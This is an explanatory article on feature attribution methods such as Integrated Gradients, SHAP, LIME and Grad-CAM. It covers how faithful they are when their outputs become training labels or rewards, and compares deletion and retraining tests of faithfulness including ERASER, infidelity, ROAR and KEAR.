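# Faithfulness of feature attributions when explanations are used to make labels

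## What feature attributions, faithfulness and label propagation are

A feature attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The parts, or features, may be the words of a sentence, the pixels of a photograph or the entries in a loan application. For an image, software usually draws the scores over the picture as a heat map. Engineers read attributions to find faults in a model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a doctor, who might read one to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

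Some systems convert the scores into labels or rewards and use them to train a second model, called the downstream model. For example, a heat map for the prediction "dog" can serve as a rough outline of the dog, and thousands of these outlines can train a program that cuts dogs out of photographs. Errors in the scores then become errors in the training data, so it matters whether the attribution is faithful, meaning that it matches what the first model did, whether or not it looks sensible to people.

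A very small model makes the idea exact. Suppose that a classifier scores photographs for the label "blond hair" using two features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent:

$$f = 0.5 \times \text{hair} + 2 \times \text{background}$$

The background might be a studio backdrop that appeared behind most of the blond people in the training photographs. A picture with both features scores 2.5, of which the hair contributes 0.5 and the background 2. These contributions are unambiguous because removing either feature lowers the score by its contribution, whether or not the other is present. In neural networks, the effect of one feature usually depends on others, and the methods below differ in how they handle this.

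### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest method multiplies each feature's value by its gradient, the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $\phi_i$ is its attribution. In the hair model the gradients are the coefficients, so gradient times input returns 0.5 and 2. The method fails where the score levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a network with one feature, whose output equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the output is flat, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero, although the feature has raised the output from 0 to 1.

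Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of every feature, such as an all-black image.

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\bigl(p(t)\bigr)\, dt, \qquad p(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $p(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, and $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at that point. In the one-feature network, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. The attributions from this method always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

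Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take a model that multiplies two features, $f = x_1 x_2$, at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2 with a baseline of (0, 0), but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 with a baseline of (1, 0). Both attributions are correct for their baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only their method, Integrated Gradients, satisfies a short list of desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Their own four proofs of uniqueness hold within a restricted class of attribution methods.

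LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients. It makes many copies of the input with random features removed, records the model's score for each copy, and fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, to the results:

$$\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The mask $z$ records which features stayed in a copy, and $x_z$ is the copy. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity in $g$. The coefficients of the fitted $g$ are the attributions. Many copies, such as a sentence with half its words deleted, are out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the model's training data), so the fit may partly describe how the model behaves on damaged text.

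Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model with $d$ features, which together form the set $N$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the features in $S$ are present. The difference on the right is what feature $i$ adds to the features already there, and the fraction turns the sum into an average over every order in which the features could arrive. In the hair model, the hair adds 0.5 whether it arrives first or second.

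An exact calculation needs the score for all $2^d$ subsets, which is generally infeasible beyond 20 features, according to Sarpong and Commey. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the family of methods built on this formula, therefore relies mostly on estimates and shortcuts. KernelSHAP, one of these methods, fits a LIME-style regression with weights that make its coefficients equal the Shapley values. Users must also decide how to represent a missing feature. They can replace it with a reference value or average over the values it would probably take given the other features, and the two methods generally give different results when features are correlated.

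In language models of the transformer type, attention weights look like attributions that come free with the prediction. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes how much information to draw from every other token. The weight of token $j$ for token $i$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{m})}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $m$ that the network computes for the two tokens. The weights are positive and sum to 1. Reading them as contributions assumes that a token with a large weight also had a large effect on the output, which need not be so. Sarpong and Commey recount experiments in which quite different attention weights left the prediction identical or nearly so. A large model also has many layers of attention, and a method called attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to trace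 the flow from input to output.

The remaining two methods apply to convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors over an image. Each detector $k$ produces a feature map $A^k$, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that average each feature map over the whole image and then combine the averages, with weights $w_k^c$, into a score for class $c$. The same weights can combine the maps themselves, which gives the class activation map (CAM) at grid position $(u, v)$:

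$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_k^c \, A^k(u,v)$$

The values of the map sum to the class score, up to a constant factor, so the map shows exactly how the score divides over the grid. It shows less precisely where the evidence lies in the image, because each cell responds to a patch wider than the area it covers. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image assumes that the evidence lay directly beneath each cell.

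CAM works only on networks built in that way. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), replaces the built-in weights with averaged gradients and so works on convolutional networks in general:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, $Z$ is the number of grid positions, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the evidence in favour of the class. On a CAM-type network, the two sets of weights agree up to a constant factor. On other networks, averaging the gradients can lose information. If a feature map raises the score on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, its average gradient is zero and the heat map omits it, although both halves affected the score. A later variant, HiResCAM,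 drops the averaging for this reason.

Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all return 0.5 and 2 for the hair model when the baseline is zero, and so does LIME if its penalty is switched off. On real networks, the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both rank the features in the same order. Some of this disagreement comes from different baselines or different notions of absence, so it doesn't prove that one of the two explanations is wrong. But anyone who turns attributions into labels will still get different labels from different methods.

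### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating two qualities that earlier work on explanations often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the hair model, a heat map concentrated on the hair is plausible, because a person would look at the hair to judge its colour, but it is unfaithful, because the background supplied 2 of the 2.5 points. A heat map with four fifths of its weight on the background would be faithful, but most viewers would think it was a mistake.

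Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also rule out comparisons with human-made answer keys, because these favour maps of what the model should have used. They distrust tests of whether explanations help people perform better, and give the example of a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlights on content words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was random.

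Plausible but unfaithful explanations can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but false explanation of why the model made it. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (2024), Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch cite studies in which such explanations could hide a model's reliance on race or gender. They also warn against confusing what a model encodes with what it uses. A translation model may represent the grammar of a sentence without using it to translate, and a photograph classifier may detect hair without giving it much weight.

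Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a counterexample can be found for every method. They prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input. This is useful when explanations are used to make labels, because it helps to know which inputs get wrong scores as well as how often the scores are wrong.

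Deciding what an attribution should match is also difficult. For the model $f = x_1 x_2$, no single number is the true contribution of $x_1$, because its effect depends on $x_2$. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that requiring an explanation to be accurate leaves such choices open. One can read the same scores as a forecast of how the output would change, as a ranking of the features, or as a way to select a rationale, the set of features given as the reason for the output. Shanklin et al. prove that common measures, including comprehensiveness (the fall in the model's score when the rationale is removed) and sufficiency (the fall when only the rationale is kept), can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the purpose of the explanation has to determine which reading applies.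 When the purpose is to make labels, the reading depends largely on the labelling procedure. For example, if the procedure keeps only the highest-scoring pixels, the right pixels must rank highest, but their exact scores don't matter.

### How an attribution becomes a label

A pseudo-label is a label produced by a model or algorithm and used in training as if a person had given it. Pseudo-labels are useful because human labelling is slow, especially when someone has to trace the outline of every object by hand. Label propagation is another way to reduce this work. It extends labels from a few annotated items to many similar ones. Label spreading is one graph algorithm for this.

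An attribution can help make a label by determining which part of the input the label applies to. A classifier labels a whole photograph "dog", and the heat map determines which pixels get that label. Zhou and colleagues kept the regions where the class activation map exceeded 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected one. Selvaraju and colleagues did the same with Grad-CAM at 15%, and also used their maps to train a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. The same idea works on text, where high scores identify the words that a label or reward applies to.

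The boxes were surprisingly good for a network that had never seen one in training. In a large public image-recognition contest that allows five guesses per image, Zhou and colleagues' network had an error of 42.9%, or 37.1% with some hand-tuned rules for choosing boxes. AlexNet, an older network trained on boxes drawn by people, had an error of 34.2%. GoogLeNet, the architecture they had based their own network on, did better still, with an error of 26.7% when trained on human-drawn boxes.

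The other way to make labels from attributions is to give the same label to items whose attributions are similar. Suppose that three photographs go through networks that score hair and background, with attributions of (0.5, 2), (0.4, 1.8) and (2, 0.3). The first two are close together. If a person marks the first "relies on the background", an algorithm can copy that label to the second but not the third. The first two photographs may otherwise have little in common, since the procedure compares only their attributions.

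The two routes are vulnerable to different mistakes. If a faulty method always swaps the scores for hair and background, every label that depends on location will be wrong. The groups based on similarity will stay the same, because the swap doesn't change the distances between items, but the person who inspects a group will give it the wrong name, and the algorithm will copy that name to every member. A method that errs on only some items damages the grouping as well.

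### Three sources of a wrong label

A label derived from an attribution can be wrong because the attribution is unfaithful, which is an explanation error. If the hair model's heat map falls on the hair and someone records "this model uses hair", the record is false. However, the same map would correctly identify which pixels show hair. An unfaithful explanation can therefore produce a good label by luck, so good labels are weak evidence that the explanation was faithful.

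The size of such errors in practice is hard to establish. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their heat maps for 2,510 photographs with the effect of covering each photograph one patch at a time. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 to 0.220 for three earlier methods. They took this as a sign of greater faithfulness. It suggests that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the earlier methods, but 0.254 is still a weak correlation. Covering patches is also an imperfect standard, because the network may never have seen a photograph with a piece missing.

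A label can also be wrong because of a model error, where the explained model uses the wrong feature and the attribution correctly shows it. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to separate doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a test set. Grad-CAM's heat maps highlighted the face and hairstyle. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had learned to tell men from women. Two results suggest that the heat maps were right. The classifier mistook female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and accuracy rose to 90% after the researchers balanced the training pictures. Pixel labels for "nurse" taken from those maps would still have marked faces and hair, and a more faithful attribution method would have marked them more precisely.

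The third source is a mismatch between what the attribution measures and what the label is meant to record, even though the model is sound and the attribution is faithful. For example, the class activation maps of Zhou and colleagues mark the head of a hen and the plates of a barbell. A classifier can reasonably recognise a hen by its head, so the map correctly shows which pixels decided the class. But it omits most of the bird, so it is wrong as a label of which pixels belong to the hen.

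Some cases are hard to sort. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf beneath the insect also receives high scores. A pixel label that includes the leaf comes from a mismatched question if the leaf is fair evidence for the species, but from a model error if the network would call any insect on such a leaf a cabbage butterfly. They could think of no empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, or either of these from side effects of altering the input, and they turned to mathematical requirements instead. Sorting is still worth attempting because the remedies differ. The remedy for an explanation error is a better attribution method, for a model error it is better training data or a different model, and for a mismatched question it is labels from some other source.

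### Why scale changes the weight of an explanation error

An explanation error often does little damage when a person looks at a single heat map. The viewer can also see the photograph, knows what a dog looks like, and can ignore an odd patch or ask for a second opinion. The error usually affects only that one judgement. A judge deciding a defendant's future is an exception, because a single decision has grave consequences and the judge cannot check the explanation against anything else.

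A system that computes thousands of labels from heat maps removes most of these protections. If one map in ten is wrong, a set of 50,000 images contains 5,000 wrong labels, and people will check only a small sample of them. Random errors may partly cancel in training, but attribution methods also make systematic errors, which do not cancel. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies each score by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero for a black pixel, so black pixels receive no attribution however much they affected the model's output. A person looking at the heat map of a black dog can mentally fill in the missing region, but a downstream model trained on thousands of such maps learns to exclude black fur from the dog.

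The usual checks can miss an error like that. If the developers test the downstream model on held-out automatic labels, those labels have the same holes, and the model scores well for reproducing them. If people review a sample, they will reject maps that look odd and pass those that look convincing, which selects for plausibility. Reviewers can catch the hole in the dog because they know where the dog is. But when the label records which feature a model used, they don't know the right answer, and in the hair model they would approve the map on the hair and reject the map on the background.

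## Testing by deletion

People can remove the features that an attribution highlights and run the model again to test whether it used them, which they cannot judge by eye. If the hair in a photograph contributed to the prediction "blond hair", covering the hair should lower the score. The simplest form of this test takes little enough computation to run on every item in a large dataset. However, covering part of a photograph also makes it unusual, and this alone may lower the score.

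### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two deletion tests of faithfulness for text classifiers. They also gathered seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer. The texts range from pairs of short sentences, averaging about 16 tokens, to full articles on medical trials, averaging nearly 4,800. The deletion tests don't use the human marks, which are there to measure plausibility.

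Both tests start from a text $x$ for which the classifier predicts class $j$ with probability $m(x)_j$. The tester takes a rationale $r$, often the few highest-scored words of an attribution, deletes it from the text and runs the classifier again. The tester then records the new probability of the original class, even if another class now has a higher one. The fall is the comprehensiveness:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

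If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3, comprehensiveness is 0.6. A value near zero means that the prediction barely depended on the rationale, given the rest of the text. The second test does the reverse and deletes everything except the rationale:

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

For sufficiency, a low value is good. If the rationale alone still gives 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05, and those few words were nearly enough to produce the prediction. The value can be negative if the deleted words were evidence against the class.

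Longer rationales have an advantage in both tests. A rationale that contains the whole text has a sufficiency of zero, and deleting it leaves the model with no input. Comparisons are therefore fair only between rationales of the same length. Some later measures average the result over several lengths. This avoids choosing one length, but it can hide that an attribution does well at one length and badly at another.

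DeYoung and colleagues made modest claims for these tests. They called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question and declined to rank models by any single measure.

### Infidelity

A rationale discards the sizes of the scores. Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses all of them. In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues, with $f$ for the model's score and $\phi$ for the attribution, it is

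$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi \cdot I - [\,f(x) - f(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The perturbation $I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution that the tester chooses. When each feature is a word that is either present (1) or absent (0), $I$ contains a 1 for every word to delete, and $\phi \cdot I$ is the sum of those words' attribution scores. The tester uses this sum to predict how far the model's score will fall, deletes the words, measures the actual fall and squares the difference. Infidelity is the average of these squared differences over many random perturbations, so lower values are better.

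For the hair model of the previous section, the attribution (0.5, 2) predicts every fall in the output exactly, so its infidelity is zero. The swapped attribution (2, 0.5) is wrong by 1.5 whenever the tester removes one feature, which gives an infidelity of 2.25. But if the tester always removes both features together, the swapped attribution also scores zero, because its sum is correct. Infidelity therefore depends on which deletions the tester chooses.

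### An example in which the tests disagree

Suppose that a model reads a text of three words, a, b and c, and gives these scores to the full text and to its parts:

| Words present | abc | ab | ac | bc | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Two attribution methods each have to name one word as the rationale. One names a and the other names b.

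| Rationale | Score when kept alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score when removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| {b} | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The rationale {a} is better on sufficiency, but {b} is better on comprehensiveness. The word a is strong on its own, but deleting it lowers the score only a little because b and c together can almost replace it. Although b is weak on its own, deleting it lowers the score to 0.6 because c adds nothing to a. A two-word rationale {a, b} would beat both, with a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.7, so the two measures conflict here because the rationale is limited to one word. Systems that pass on a fixed number of words or pixels face the same restriction.

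Infidelity does not settle which attribution is more faithful, because it can rank the same two attributions of the same model differently depending on how many words the tester deletes at a time. Scoring each word by the fall in the model's output when that word alone is deleted gives (0.1, 0.3, 0), which puts b first. The Shapley values are about (0.42, 0.32, 0.17) if the empty text scores 0, which puts a first. When the tester deletes one word at a time, the single-deletion scores have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.043. When the tester deletes two words at a time, the infidelity of the single-deletion scores rises to 0.15 and that of the Shapley values falls to 0.016.

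Shanklin and colleagues prove that measures such as infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict, using a model with four features and three attributions. Each measure gives the best score to a different attribution.

### Three families of criteria

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in a common form to find out where such conflicts come from. Each criterion specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the responses into one number. The eight criteria fall into three families.

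Criteria of correspondence check how well the attribution predicts changes in the model's score. They include infidelity and faithfulness correlation, which checks only whether larger sums of attributions go with larger falls in the score. Criteria of dependence, such as comprehensiveness, check whether disturbing the highlighted features changes the score. Criteria of retained support and invariance include sufficiency, as well as tests that an attribution passes if the prediction stays the same when features outside the highlighted set are disturbed.

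Shanklin and colleagues then use the three-word example to suggest that the disagreement is not due to measurement error, since every score in the example is known exactly and the conflict remains. They also reject the possibility that researchers hold rival concepts of faithfulness, because all eight criteria judge an explanation by the same evidence, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. This second argument is weaker. Their common form admits only criteria that use such evidence, so the agreement partly reflects which criteria they included. They leave out tests that retrain the model, for example.

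One view is that an explanation's purpose has to determine its meaning. A reader can take a list of highlighted words to mean "the prediction depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the prediction", and each meaning requires a different test.

They work this out for credit notices in the United States, where a lender who refuses credit must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by Shapley values, computed relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues invent an applicant for whom a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the joint factors, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor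 would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If one purpose of the notice is to help applicants find errors in their records, it omits the most useful entries.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice but make others wrong. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so the notice would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the purpose of a notice narrows the choice of method but does not always settle it. The choice is usually clearer for labelling procedures, because their developers know what the next program will do with the highlighted part.

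### The problem of damaged inputs

All of these tests run the model on inputs that may be out-of-distribution. An attribution could therefore have a high comprehensiveness score because removing the words it selects produces especially strange text.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. A standard image network, ResNet-50, correctly classified 76.68% of the intact ImageNet test photographs. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for classification, but the original network could not use it because it had not been trained on such images.

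A drop in accuracy after deletion is hard to interpret without comparing it to the drop from random deletion. If deleting random pixels takes accuracy to nearly zero, a method that highlights useless pixels will appear to have found essential ones. This effect is presumably smaller when fewer pixels are deleted, but the tester cannot tell how large it is from the drop alone.

Sufficiency is especially hard to interpret because keeping only a short rationale removes most of the input. If the kept words get a low score, they may have contributed little in the original text, or the model may be unable to handle fragments.

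### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with the problem. For every image in the training and test sets, they computed an attribution, ranked the pixels by it, and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average value of each colour channel. They then trained new networks on the altered training images and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. If the attribution ranked the important pixels highest, these networks should do worse than networks trained on images with randomly chosen pixels replaced. The experiment covered 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image collections and required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each.

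Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals) are popular methods, but they did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared attributions, while VarGrad takes the variance of the attributions. Classic SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions without squaring them, did worse than a single estimate.

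If these results measure faithfulness, labels made from Integrated Gradients would be about as good as labels placed at random. There are several reasons to doubt that they do, including the researchers' own demonstration of why retraining is necessary. They generated artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as they removed the top features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones.

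However, the model in this demonstration was linear. A linear model that gave the 12 features no weight would perform just as well whatever values replaced them, so the original model must have been using them. All 16 features share a source of noise, and a model can use the 12 uninformative ones to subtract that noise from the other four. The ranking was wrong about which features are informative about the label but partly right about which features the model used, and only the test without retraining detected this.

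ROAR thus measures how much information about the label a new model can find in what remains, while faithfulness concerns the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated network is a different one, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the original model very likely used the removed pixels. It is harder to interpret a result where accuracy does not fall, because the removed pixels may have been useless or other pixels may have contained the same information. The second possibility is common in photographs, where neighbouring pixels are similar.

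Removing pixels can also add information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If an attribution covers a bird exactly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the network can learn to recognise. A precise attribution could therefore do worse in ROAR than a vague one. Consistent with this, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to the blurriness of attributions, both in ROAR and in a later variant, ROAD.

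### The sign problem and its remedy

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) identified a more specific fault. ROAR removes features from the highest score downwards, so features with large negative scores stay in the image until the end. These features can be highly informative, because a negative score often means that a feature is stronger evidence for another class, and the two classes may share it. Once the higher-scoring features are gone, a retrained network can learn to recognise the class from the remaining ones and keep its accuracy high, even though the attribution was correct.

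Part of an object can count against the correct class because of how classifiers compute probabilities. A network usually computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose that a patch of feathers raises the raw score for "kite" by 1 and the scores for several other birds by 2. The probability of "kite" falls because the competing classes gain more. An accurate attribution for the probability will therefore give the feathers a negative score, so ROAR will leave them in place and the retrained network will use them.

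The simplest remedy is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. In an example with Integrated Gradients and 90% of the features removed, this version gave the lowest accuracy of the schemes compared, 6% below random removal. An attribution that finds relevant features would be expected to produce this result, which is the opposite of the original conclusion about the method. The sign problem may also help explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well in the first ROAR experiments, since squares and variances are never negative. Averaging over noise could have contributed too, so this explanation is at best partial.

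Ignoring the sign does not solve the problem of redundant features, so Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test. In KEAR (keep and retrain), they keep the highest-scored features, remove the rest and train a new network on what is left. A good attribution now produces high accuracy. In the same example, networks trained under KEAR were over 20% more accurate than those trained under ROAR, so the top tenth of the pixels was far more informative than the bottom tenth.

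KEAR does not require an attribution to find every informative feature in the data, since a model need not use them all. But reversing ROAR also changes the kind of test, from one of dependence with retraining added to one of retained support. In the three-word example, a method that names *a* could do well in KEAR even though the model hardly needs *a* when *b* and *c* are present. KEAR also has the problem of telltale shapes, since the outline of the kept pixels may reveal the class.

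Retraining also takes a lot of compute, because it requires an attribution for every training image and a full training run for each setting. Cai and colleagues suggest fine-tuning instead, which means briefly training the existing network further on altered images. In the fastest version, they adjust only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is 100 times faster than KEAR. It also keeps the test closer to the model being explained, because the earlier layers don't change.

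Fine-tuning does not settle what should replace the missing pixels. Some researchers have tried more natural replacements, including image content from generative models. Cai and colleagues object that many attributions are defined relative to a baseline, so a test with a different replacement no longer measures what the attribution describes. The original ROAR experiments have this problem. Hooker and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients relative to a black image, which gives black pixels no attribution. But they replaced pixels with the average colour, so replacing a black pixel still changed the image.

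### Training the model on masked inputs

Retraining fits a new model to inputs with deleted features. Alternatively, the original model can be trained on such inputs, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. Data other than images can also require a correction of this kind. Shanklin and colleagues cite Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) among those who examined how out-of-distribution inputs can distort evaluations based on feature removal.

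The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) train the model to restore tokens that have been randomly replaced with a special mask, varying the share of masked tokens from none to all. The model learns to treat the mask as missing information, so masking a word during a test gives it a kind of input it was trained on. The attribution of an input token is the change in the output's raw score when the mask replaces that token. The company credits earlier work from 2024 with doing the same by fine-tuning an existing model.

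Madsen and colleagues split faithfulness into two conditions. Validity means that training covered the alterations used in the test. Agreement means that the attribution predicts the effects of those alterations within a stated tolerance. The split is useful because masked training ensures validity much more directly than agreement. A score obtained by masking one token matches the effect of masking that token by definition, but it need not predict the effect of masking several. In the three-word example, the single-deletion scores for a and b add up to 0.4, while deleting both lowers the score by 0.7, and no amount of masked training would make these numbers equal.

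Validity also has limits. When an attribution is good, a deletion test removes nearly every positive word from a review and leaves the rest, which random masks rarely do. A model that has learned to fill gaps will also infer a masked word from its neighbours. If the context makes the word obvious, masking it changes little, and the word gets a low score even though the model may have used it when it was present. Masking in this way is close to averaging over the word's probable values, which is a reasonable definition of absence but differs from replacing the word with something neutral.

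The approach also requires control over training. Developers who already depend on another model would have to replace or fine-tune it, and after fine-tuning the attributions describe the altered model. Guide Labs claims that its model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

### A test on internal features

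Deletion tests can also work inside a network. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions for the internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They obtained 32,768 features from the model's layer 7 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many signals, only a few of which are active at a time.

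The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a sentence's sentiment from the language model's internal features, and computed SHAP scores for the probe. They selected 116 features that were reasonably active and had some weight in the probe. They then slightly raised each feature's activity in the language model and measured how much this changed the model's tendency to predict "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. If the attributions were faithful to the language model, features with large scores should have large effects, and the signs should match.

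With a linear probe, the size of the SHAP scores had a weak but statistically significant rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects. When signs were included, the correlation was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. A small neural network probe gave similar results, with correlations of 0.279 without signs and −0.157 with them, the latter again not significant. The attributions therefore carried some information about which features mattered, but the test detected none about whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful".

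Part of the failure on direction may come from averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean activity in those sentences and in a background sample. Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so the two means should be almost equal, and the sign of their difference depends largely on chance. The probe's weights, which do not include this difference, correlated with direction at 0.410.

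Scores for single sentences did somewhat better than averages over the dataset. When the researchers switched off features active in a sentence, instead of raising them, the correlation with direction was 0.144 for the sentence's own linear-probe scores and −0.311 for the averages. This suggests taking the sign from the item being labelled instead of from a dataset average, though a correlation of 0.144 is too low to trust for individual labels.

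Agreement between methods did not indicate accuracy. For the neural-network probe, attributions from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-times-input method correlated much more strongly with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. A developer who accepted a label whenever two of these methods agreed would often accept an error they shared.

In a small test with known ground truth, the researchers edited sentences and checked whether the attributions identified the internal features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 when they added a clause with a clear sentiment, but only 0.520 when they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that deleting a word changes many features, each by too little to stand out.

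The result for importance is best read as tentative. SHAP explained the probe, while the effects came from GPT-2. A low correlation could therefore mean that SHAP was faithful to the probe and that the probe detects sentiment differently from how GPT-2 uses it. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task. In a separate check with random draws of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after correction across draws.

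### Which test fits which label

When a system passes only the rationale to the next model, the relevant tests are those that measure retained support. The next model never sees the deleted words, so it does not matter whether the first model could have managed without the rationale. In the three-word example, a developer who can pass on one word should choose *a*, which keeps the score at 0.6, over *b*, which leaves 0.2. Sufficiency measures retained support for the first model. KEAR is closer to the actual use because it trains a new model on only the kept features. However, high accuracy in such a test does not prove that the rationale is good, because the selection itself can reveal the answer (label leakage).

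If a system uses numerical attribution scores directly, for example as rewards, the test should check that each score matches the measured effect of perturbing its token, in both size and sign. The perturbations should resemble the changes that the reward will encourage. A method that recovers only the importance of each token is not enough, because a score with the wrong sign will push the downstream model in the wrong direction.

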